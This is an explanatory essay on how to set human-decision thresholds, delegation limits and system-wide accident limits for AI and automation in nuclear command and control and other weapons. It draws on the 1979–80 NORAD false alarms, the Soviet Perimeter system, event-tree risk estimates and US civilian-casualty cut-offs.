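# Setting human-decision thresholds and delegation margins for automated control of nuclear and other high-stakes weapons

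## What a human threshold is and which weapons it concerns

A human-decision threshold is the kind of act, or the level of real harm, at or above which a person rather than a machine must decide. Armed forces have to choose where to set it because computers already sort missile warnings, help plan strikes and fire some defensive weapons without anyone pressing a button. The choice is gravest for nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack and to order or prevent the use of its own nuclear weapons. It also arises for air and missile defences, armed drones used in large numbers and offensive cyber weapons.

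### A warning in June 1980

At 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, a duty controller ordered the alert crews into their bombers and tankers to start the engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction on Pavel Podvig's blog about Russian nuclear forces, puts the first "all clear" at 2.28. It came from NORAD, the North American headquarters that receives data from every warning sensor, and none of those sensors had detected anything. The crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

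Then the displays showed incoming missiles again, with 2,020 land-based missiles on those in Nebraska at 2.31 and 200 submarine-launched missiles on those at the Pentagon at 2.37. NORAD assessed the data as false at 2.40. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the matter to a conference of more senior people, and at 2.51 a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2.58. Engineers traced the fault to a 47-cent chip that had inserted the digit 2 at random into a routine message giving the number of incoming missiles. The fault recurred on 6 June, and according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines again.

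Nobody ordered a nuclear launch on either day, and the conference that brings in the president never met. But the procedures already specified who could order each act. A duty controller could have engines started at his own discretion and could reverse that step. The senior conference could order the launch of the airborne command posts. Only the president could order nuclear use. If software replaces any of these people, its designers must decide which of these acts it may perform.

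### From sensor to weapon

The path from a warning to the use of a weapon has six stages: sensing, assessment, recommendation, authorisation, transmission and execution. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American version in detail.

Satellites first detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missiles. The United States wants two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before treating it as real. The first missile-warning radars, designed in the mid-1950s, already used automatic signal processing to pick possible launches out of cluttered returns, because operators could not do this unaided.

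At the assessment stage, officers in several command centres compare their information and confer. In 1979 and 1980 they held between 1,500 and 2,000 first-level conferences a year, and judged fewer than 100 events a year to be possible threats to North America. Many current proposals for AI at this stage would have software merge data from many sensors and distinguish missiles from space debris or solar reflections. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for identifying missile trajectories. For the recommendation stage, where Strategic Command prepares strike options, Hays describes proposals for software that would simulate an adversary's reactions and suggest options the staff had missed.

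The president authorises the decision to launch and proves his identity with codes on a card. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all the steps up to this point, and an attack from a submarine only a few. Most analysts would keep software out of this stage. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have all made some promise of human control.

Transmission of the order, by contrast, has long been partly automatic. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes an American network from 1968 that a person had to start, but that could then keep sending the order even if an attack destroyed the command centres. At the last stage, execution, crews authenticate the order, two people must act together, and electronic locks keep most weapons from arming without a code. Hays points out that the locks were designed to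 slow the process down, whereas people usually want automation to speed things up.

A false alarm on 9 November 1979 shows how far an error can travel along this chain by itself. Someone had inadvertently fed a test scenario into NORAD's warning computer, and the system, as designed, automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, officers rejected the warning in under six minutes. Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says instead that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. The two accounts conflict, and Brown's memo also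 supplied reassuring points for use with Congress, the press and allies.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He thought AI was almost certain to enter them indirectly, through intelligence tools and conventional systems whose outputs reach the same leaders. A president could then keep sole authority at the fourth stage while relying on an account of the situation that software had put together in the first three.

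### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

Official and campaign-group definitions of human control differ over weapons that operators have little time to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon counts a weapon as "in the loop" if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself after launch can qualify. A weapon is "on the loop", or supervised, if operators can monitor and halt it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the same three categories (in, on and out of the loop) but treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous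 if the supervision is very limited. A weapon whose gunner has two seconds to press "stop" is therefore on the loop by the Pentagon's definition but effectively out of the loop by Human Rights Watch's. The Human Rights Watch definition seems to me the better guide for a designer, because operators can't restrain a weapon if they don't have time to stop it.

Some writers criticize the vocabulary itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people routinely confuse the categories. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that talk of a loop implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, accepts that the image is appealing as a simplification but argues for "meaningful human control". For nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop"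 and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds a broad but loose consensus among governments on keeping a human in the loop, but no agreed definition of how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

The terms are much less confusing when applied to one function at a time. The same warning system can have people out of the loop when it filters radar returns, on the loop when it passes alerts to other centres, and in the loop when someone must declare an attack real. The terms don't specify which arrangement each function needs.

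### Threshold, delegation limit and margin

The delegation limit is the highest level of estimated harm at which the machine may act alone, and the margin is the gap between that limit and the threshold. No state publishes such numbers for its nuclear forces, so the following example is invented.

Suppose a battery defends a town against drones, and the wreckage of those it shoots down falls on the streets. Its designers set the human threshold at ten, meaning that a person must approve any shot that would actually injure ten or more people on the ground. Before firing, the battery can only estimate the number of injuries from the drone's track, the wind and the number of people usually outdoors at that hour. If it could fire alone on any estimate below ten, it might injure ten or more people when the estimate was too low, without anyone having decided to accept that. The designers therefore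 set the delegation limit at four, which leaves a margin of six.

On an estimate of three, the battery fires alone. On an estimate of seven it waits for a person, although seven is below the threshold and the real figure might turn out to be two. Write *T* for the threshold, *D* for the delegation limit, *H* for the real harm and *E* for the estimate. The failure to avoid is the machine acting alone on something that belonged to a person, which means *H* ≥ *T* while *E* ≤ *D*. Subtracting one from the other gives

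*H* − *E* ≥ *T* − *D*.

So the failure can happen only when the estimate is too low by at least the margin, which here is six. But people must now judge every case estimated above four, many of them harmless, while more drones arrive.

For nuclear weapons, it makes more sense to define the threshold by type of act than by level of harm, since any use would exceed whatever harm a designer might allow a machine to cause. The margin then consists of acts too. A state that reserves launch for its president can also bar the machine from taking steps that lead up to a launch, or that an adversary might mistake for one, such as sending bomber crews to start their engines.

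In this version, errors of estimation become errors of description. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe software that detects the fuelling of a missile. If it reports "fueling", an analyst will probably look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", the report already includes a conclusion that the analyst was supposed to reach.

An automation step is one increase in what the machine may do alone. Raising the battery's limit from four to five is a step, and so is letting warning software alert other command centres without an operator's confirmation. A planned series of steps is an automation ramp. Steps can also build up without a plan, since each can look too small to need its own decision. Depp and Scharre warn of this "creeping automation" in nuclear operations where states have no formal agreements.

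### The always/never dilemma

Referring every decision to people can be risky, because nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, and John Steinbruner described the same conflict as one between positive control (the "always") and negative control (the "never"). Horowitz and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's judgement that meeting both demands in full is effectively "impossible".

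Measures that make weapons more dependable under a legitimate order tend to increase the danger from unauthorized or accidental use, and vice versa. Arming codes protect against a rogue crew but add a way for a legitimate order to fail. Fast retargeting helps in a war but makes an accidental launch far worse. After the Cold War, Russia took its missiles off their American targets, but Horowitz and colleagues report that the missiles would automatically revert to those targets if launched without a flight plan.

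In warning systems, the dilemma is between false alarms, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening, and missed attacks, which are real attacks the system fails to report. With the same sensors, requiring less evidence before reporting an attack leads to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Only better information reduces both. States weigh the two errors differently. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on Lora Saalman's research, report that American officials worried first about false alarms, while Chinese officials, less sure that their forces would survive a surprise strike, worried more about missing a real attack. They expect states with this doubt about their forces to find automation more attractive.

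The always/never rule, however, permits a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm. Hays states the rule's second half as a ban on nuclear use without explicit presidential authorisation. Such a launch would satisfy both halves, because the weapons would work as ordered and nobody would have used them without an order. A threshold at the moment of authorisation would not prevent this, so it has to come with limits on what machines may do earlier in the chain, when the president is forming a view of events.

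### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer to the dilemma was Perimeter, which Western writers often call a "dead hand." On most accounts it would not have launched by itself, though Western writers sometimes describe it that way. Horowitz and colleagues, working largely from interviews with former Soviet officers, describe the following sequence. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would then be responsible for launching communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

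The accounts disagree on some points. Some former officials said the Soviet Union studied and perhaps developed a dead hand but never deployed it, and it is unclear whether they meant Perimeter or a fully automatic system. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. Depp and Scharre note that senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018.

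Perimeter had a saner purpose than its reputation suggests. Soviet leaders who received an ambiguous warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed them, so in that respect the system guarded against launching on a false alarm. It automated sensing, assessment and the transfer of authority, and left the final act to relatively junior officers, cut off from their superiors, who might have known little more than that the decision was now theirs. Because even this system had a human in the loop, a threshold has to specify who decides and with what information, as well as requiring that a person decide. Some American analysts have since proposed a dead hand for the United States.

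### The other arsenals

Air and missile defences have only seconds or minutes to work, so many countries already had defences that responded automatically to incoming munitions when Human Rights Watch surveyed the field in 2012. Most shots destroy a missile or a shell and harm nobody, but a mistaken one can destroy an aircraft, and a hit cannot be undone. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with humans in the loop, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Such errors are terrible, but their harm is limited, so designers can reasonably delegate some engagements and reserve others for humans. Interceptors against strategic missiles are a special case, and Depp and Scharre recall that in the 1980s Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for them.

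The difficulty with armed drones is their number. One small drone does limited damage, and its operators can often recall it before it strikes, but a thousand drones following the same faulty rule can repeat one error a thousand times before anyone notices. Designers therefore need to limit the running total across strikes as well as each strike. This is pressing because the United States announced a command for drone warfare at the end of September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). Two months later, officials were still working to give it firm shape (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

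Drones that carry nuclear weapons would belong with the nuclear arsenal. Depp and Scharre argue that sending one on patrol differs from launching a missile because launching the drone is not yet a decision to strike, and everything after launch depends on a radio link and onboard software.

Offensive cyber weapons can act faster than any operator can follow, and their effects are the hardest to estimate beforehand. Some effects can be reversed, for example by restoring data from a backup, but others spread to machines the attacker did not mean to affect. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, the source of the American loop definitions, does not cover cyber weapons, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

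Nuclear weapons differ from the others in scale and largely in reversibility, since a ballistic missile cannot be recalled in flight, although bombers can. But the arsenals overlap more than the list suggests. Hays notes that the satellites certified to carry American nuclear orders carry conventional traffic most of the time. If a cyber weapon disabled one of them to disrupt a conventional battle, the software estimating its harm might rate this as a modest attack on a communications link, while the United States could see it as the start of a nuclear strike.

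## Listing what the machine does and setting a limit on accidents

Before designers decide what a machine may do alone, they need a list of what it already does. The list would be long for the United States. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the American nuclear command system has over 200 components and that its early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. The memo grades uses of AI only roughly. It treats software that models how warheads age as less operationally risky than software for early warning or decision support, although a poorly secured warhead model could still leak weapons data.

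### An inventory of functions

Designers can grade each function by the worst outcome an error could cause, whether anyone could undo that outcome, and how long people have to correct the error before it does harm. The table grades seven functions this way, including sensor fusion, which merges the readings of several sensors into one picture. The grades are illustrative because no state publishes its own.

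| Function | Worst outcome of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A weapon or sensor fails when needed | Yes, by repair | Days or weeks |
| Message routing | Command posts receive a false warning, or a real order never arrives | Only until someone acts on it | Minutes |
| Sensor fusion | The merged picture contains an attack that is not happening, or omits a real one | Only until someone acts on it | Minutes |
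| Attack assessment | The president hears, with high confidence, of an attack that is not happening | Only until the launch order | From about 20 minutes to none |
| Strike planning | An order sets off a larger or different strike than the president intended | Yes, before the order | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
| Interceptor firing | A battery shoots down an airliner | No | Seconds |
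| Launch | Nuclear war | Not for missiles | None |

The range for attack assessment draws on Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In their appendix, they estimate that American leaders would have between 8 and 22 minutes to decide how to respond to land-based missiles if both satellites and radars must confirm the attack. For missiles from a nearby submarine, their best guess is effectively zero. They put the average time needed to resolve a first-level alarm at one to six minutes, so leaders facing a submarine attack might have to decide before anyone had finished checking the alarm.

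Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds some tests that help with the middle rows, such as whether people can compare the output with a clear ground truth, whether the rest of the system can work if the AI fails, and whether something similar already runs in commercial use. Predictive maintenance, where software flags parts that are about to fail, does well on all of these. Judging an adversary's intent does badly, because nobody can check the answer in time. Lin thinks the criteria have no common scale, so he would count how many an application meets rather than combine them into a score. But a count can mislead, because an application that meets five criteria and fails on the stakes is still dangerous. The worst grade in a row should therefore govern the whole row.

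Designers are most likely to grade message routing too leniently. The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip in a communications multiplexer, which put the finished results of NORAD's analysis into messages for other command posts and did no analysis of its own. Yet *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, called the communications segment "the single most critical element" of NORAD's computer system because all traffic passed through it.

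### Following the data

Shanahan argues that AI will reach nuclear decisions indirectly, so an inventory organised by who may order what would miss much of the danger. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and far more conventional and intelligence systems feed into them or could. Shanahan's examples include the computer-vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that help staff with mission analysis. Neither has any authority over nuclear weapons, but an error in either can pass into an intelligence assessment and then into a briefing, where the people in the room may not know that AI produced it. Shanahan would therefore require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments that support nuclear options.

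Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that during the Cold War NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Suppose that an AI tool for intelligence analysts wrongly reported that an adversary was dispersing its missiles. Under a rule like NORAD's, that report and a single false sensor reading could be enough for a high-confidence warning, even though an inventory of authority would have listed the tool as office software.

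Each entry also needs to record where the function gets its data and who uses its output. The false alarm of November 1979, when someone fed a training scenario into NORAD's warning computer, shows why. Lin argues that an AI responsible for merging all the warning data would almost certainly have judged that attack to be real, since a realistic training tape contains the readings that a real attack would produce. But that depends on where the AI gets its data, because the scenario entered the system at NORAD's computer, after the sensors. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites within minutes, and neither showed an attack. Software that took its data from NORAD's computer would have made the mistake Lin describes, but software connected directly to the radars might have caught it.

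A state's inventory of its own systems leaves out its adversary's machines. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a sketch by Oliver Guest, estimates that narrow AI systems make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. Guest assigned nearly half of this increase to AI that weakens a country's ability to retaliate, for example by finding its submarines. He presents the figures as subjective views with no model behind them, and the numbers deserve little weight. But the pathway is real, and a state could face it even with no AI in its own command system.

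### A limit for the whole system

An inventory ranks functions but doesn't set a limit on total risk. To set one, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. American regulators at first told reactor operators which safety features to install, without considering how likely any given accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probabilities of whole sequences of failures, and regulators used such estimates more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They also began to specify results instead of equipment. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example, a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

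Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to agree on a similar number, such as a less than 1 in 10,000,000 chance of an accidental launch each year. This would be an accident limit, the highest yearly probability of mistaken use that the designers accept for the whole system. It would apply however a state combined people, old computers and AI. That is its main advantage over a promise to keep a human in the loop, which a state can honour while running a very dangerous system.

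The proposal leaves some details open. Barrett and colleagues distinguish an accidental launch, which happens without direction from leaders, from an inadvertent attack, which leaders order because they wrongly believe they are under attack. Saltini and Pan write of accidental launch, but they give an example of an inadvertent attack, in which false threat data leads to a strike recommendation. The limit has to cover both. States would also have to say whether it applies to each of them or to the world as a whole. If nine nuclear-armed states were each exactly at the limit, the total would be close to 1 in a million a year. It is also unclear whether tests could ever demonstrate a rate this low.

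### Working an event tree

An event tree follows one initial fault through a series of safeguards and multiplies the chances of each failing to get the chance that all of them fail. Saltini and Pan sketch one that starts with an AI system hallucinating threat data, which means generating false data and presenting it as real. Other systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may check it against the source. If both safeguards fail, staff prepare strike options based on the false data.

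Saltini and Pan give no numbers for the branches, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that a country has two serious false alarms a year. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of them, analysts miss 1 in 20 of those that get through, and the leader acts on 1 in 100 of the rest. The yearly rate of mistaken use is then

2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Each safeguard sounds respectable, but the result is a hundred times over the limit. With two alarms a year, the safeguards together could let through only one alarm in 20 million.

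No single safeguard is likely to be that reliable. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reproduce the usual four-level scale in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A system at the highest level fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Even a system that failed only once in 100,000 demands would have to be combined with other safeguards that together failed no more than once in 200.

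The multiplication is valid only if each number is the chance that a safeguard fails *given that the earlier ones have already failed*. Suppose the analysts stop looking at raw sensor data and work from the same AI output that the automatic checks use. When this output is wrong, it now misleads both. If the analysts' failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the calculation becomes

2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

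or 1 in 10,000, a thousand times over the limit. Nobody has removed a safeguard, and the organisation chart looks the same as before. This is a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

Adding more checks of the same kind gives little protection against a fault that defeats them all. Suppose one false alarm in 10,000 comes from a fault that always defeats both the automatic checks and the analysts. Even if the checks and analysts caught all the rest, the yearly rate would be 2 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 500,000, which is still twenty times the limit. Designers would do better to give the analysts a separate source of data than to hire more analysts to read the same screen.

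A full assessment needs a tree for every fault that could start such a sequence. Saltini and Pan would add up the results and compare the total with the limit. If the total were too high, the state would have to remove some of the riskier uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

The figure of two serious false alarms a year has some basis in the American record. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Over the 18 months to the end of June 1980 they counted 3,703 routine first-level conferences and another 147 on possible threats to North America. Four events went to the second level, the threat assessment conference:

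- On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a falling rocket body and reported a launch from a submarine.
- On 9 November 1979 the training scenario entered NORAD's computer.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible flight path of one appeared to reach the United States.
- On 3 June 1980 the chip failed.

GAO's audit also lists 6 June. The public record is incomplete. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports a third false alert in May or June 1980, whose details were still secret. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might transmit false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

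Officers recognized the June alarms as false mostly because they had independent information. Satellites and one type of radar fed their data directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD's, so officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon could compare NORAD's messages with the sensor data. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons for disbelief: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons were luck, because the chip happened to insert digits at random. If a fault had sent the same believable attack to every post, only the sensor data would have contradicted it. The remaining radars, including those that would track land-based missiles coming over the Arctic, sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts could not check NORAD's messages against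 it.

The repairs dealt with common causes too. Until June 1980, NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Its own staff could not see what they were transmitting. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format and installed a display of outgoing messages. The duty officer in Nebraska had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. His new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software.

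Official bodies drew different conclusions from these events. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had been in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two conclusions are compatible if the first refers to launching weapons and the second to steps such as starting engines.

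None of these alarms happened in a severe crisis, which weakens the reassuring interpretation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in November 1979 and that officers were sceptical from the start. In a crisis, according to the sources that Barrett and colleagues used, NORAD could issue a high-confidence warning after a positive reading from only one type of sensor, and would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. The requirement for two independent sensors would therefore have lapsed just when a false alarm was most dangerous. An event tree with peacetime numbers would not include this, so designers need a second tree for crises.

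### The Norwegian rocket and the leader's decision

There is almost no evidence for the last number in the tree, the chance that a leader acts on a false alarm. The usual example is the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched it to study the northern lights, but its flight looked to Russian warning officers like that of an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the message never reached the warning crew. The day after the launch, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, President Boris Yeltsin told the press that he had used his "little black case" for the first time.

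Accounts differ on how serious this was. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. It also cites Pavel Podvig, who points to some evidence that the alarm never reached Yeltsin's briefcase on the day of the launch.

The dispute affects the best-known estimate of the risk. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which a leader had explicitly considered launching on a false alarm, and found only this one. They began by treating every probability of launch from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. One case in which the leader did not launch lowers the average to one third. If Podvig's evidence is right and Yeltsin faced no such decision that day, the case no longer counts and the average returns to one half.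 They had no case from a crisis, so they kept the average of one half for crises. Replacing 0.01 with one third in the first event tree above raises the result from 1 in 100,000 a year to about 1 in 3,000.

Their full model is a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Each type of false alarm *i* arrives at random at an average rate of *xᵢ* a year, and leads to war only if several conditions hold, with probabilities *pᵢ₁*, *pᵢ₂* and so on. The yearly rate of inadvertent war is the sum over all types,

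*x* = Σ *xᵢ* × *pᵢ₁* × *pᵢ₂* × …,

and the probability of at least one such war in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). Because they did not know the inputs, they gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different draws. The false-alarm rates came from American data for 1977 to 1983, and they assumed that Russian systems behaved in much the same way. For a crisis between the two countries, they took 2% a year as the most likely value.

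The main version assumes that a launch on a false alarm is possible even in calm times. Its average probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia was 0.02 a year and its median 0.009, with the middle 90% of results between 0.0002 and 0.07. A second version assumes that such a launch can happen only in a crisis. Its average was 0.01 and its median 0.003, with a range from 0.00001 to 0.05. The lowest of these figures, 0.00001, is a hundred times the limit Saltini and Pan propose.

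### Objections to putting a number on it

The estimate is open to the objection that its inputs are invented, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this. They think they probably overestimated some inputs, such as the chance of a crisis, but may still have underestimated the total risk because the model leaves out many ways to fail. Missing data also distorted one of their results. Reducing the number of false alarms lowered the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because fewer past alarms also meant fewer cases of officers handling them safely, and the method then assigned each alarm a higher chance of reaching the leader. The historical record is not enough to verify the estimate either. They calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above 0.08 wars a year.

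Human behaviour is even harder to put into a tree. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak on human, organisational and cultural causes of accidents, so they would keep the older practice of layering safeguards. The second alarm in June 1980 is an example of this weakness, since few analysts would have included a branch for engineers setting off a nuclear alert while investigating the previous one. On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on the 3rd to try to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred, and the false data went out to Nebraska, where crews started their engines again.

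A figure such as 1 in 10,000,000 can also suggest more precision than it has. Barrett and colleagues mostly report a single significant digit and advise readers to trust ranges and trends more than particular values. Their comparisons are more useful than their totals. The median risk fell from 0.009 to 0.003 a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.005 if both lowered their alert levels half of the time. An error in a shared input, such as the leader's readiness to launch, moves all three numbers in the same direction and often leaves their order unchanged. Designers can compare two versions of a warning system in the same way, as long as they don't treat dependent safeguards as independent.

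Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to the way the AI industry sets such thresholds. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. In their view, AI companies now do both. The companies promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number, and point to a race with China to justify weaker standards. This argument supports strict numerical limits, but it also applies to Saltini and Pan's figure of 1 in 10,000,000, which the two researchers offered as an example and did not derive from anything. The figure is only ten times stricter than the benchmark for a single reactor, although a nuclear war could kill far more people than a reactor accident. Legislatures would have to debate it, and secrecy about warning systems would make it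 hard for them to check whether anyone had met it.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This complicates the broader goal Saltini and Pan start from, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If the present risk is near 0.009 a year, software that halved it would meet this goal but leave the risk at 45,000 times the absolute limit. Rejecting the software for exceeding the limit would leave the present, higher risk in place. Designers should therefore keep the absolute limit as the target for the whole system and, until the system meets it, reject any change that raises the estimated risk.

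Saltini and Pan expect that states may be unable to quantify the risk with any confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. This is a good reply if states agree in advance on what a failed estimate means. An armed force that cannot estimate how often its analysts and software would fail together does not know whether a new AI tool makes a mistaken launch more likely, and it should leave the tool out until it does. Without such a rule, officials who want the tool can choose whichever end of the estimated range supports using it, and in the main version of Barrett and colleagues' model the two ends differ by a factor of 350.

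## Setting the point above which a human must decide

Designers need a threshold to settle who should decide about a single shot or launch, because an accident limit applies to a whole system over a year. They can define the threshold by the kind of act or by the amount of harm.

### By kind or by amount

The rule "No machine may start a nuclear launch" sets a threshold by kind of act. Applying it requires no estimates, so a faulty sensor or an optimistic analyst cannot move it. Such thresholds suit acts that are few, easy to recognise and always grave. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former American officials, Chris McGuire defends one for the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He argues that leaving this decision with the president means a few stressful minutes, but that taking it away would add a large risk for little benefit.

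McGuire sees no equally clear line after the first decision. The other guest, Pranay Vaddi, imagines a president who approves one general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike targets that the president did not individually approve. Machines would then decide much of what happened in a nuclear war that a human had started.

A state can also follow the rule while leaving the human almost nothing to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin describes a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader, who is still technically in the loop. Designers can prevent this by reserving more steps for people, such as declaring an attack real.

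A threshold by amount is more useful where the same act by one weapon can have very different results, as when an interceptor fires over the sea or over a city. Designers can measure the amount in expected deaths, in how hard the act would be to reverse, or in the chance that it would widen the war. Deaths are the easiest to count, but counting them can miss the main danger, since disabling a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might kill nobody and still look like the start of a nuclear strike. Reversibility is fairly easy to judge in advance, but escalation is very hard to judge because it depends on what an adversary will believe. Acts that affect nuclear forces or their warning systems therefore need a threshold by kind, even when no deaths are expected.

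People can evade a numerical threshold without breaking it. They can underestimate the amount, split one large strike into several small ones, or raise the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. The United States used such a threshold in its air wars for more than fifteen years, and its record shows that the threshold depends heavily on the estimate.

### Casualty cut-offs in American air strikes

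The American threshold was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian and other non-combatant casualties per target that a decision-maker can authorize. If planners expected a strike to exceed that number, they had to ask someone more senior.

Defense Daily traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. Peter Gersten, who then headed the Predator operations cell, recalled that a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. A commander whose limit was six could then fire when four people were present, without having that argument.

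The cut-off varied widely. In 2003, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion*, planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein, but at 30 they had to ask President Bush or Defense Secretary Rumsfeld. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gives cut-offs of up to 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007, nine in Afghanistan in 2010, and up to ten in parts of Iraq and Syria by 2016. The cut-off for Afghanistan was zero by 2017, which McDonell (2017) attributes to the damage that civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. Gersten said the cut-off depended on the target, with 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander.

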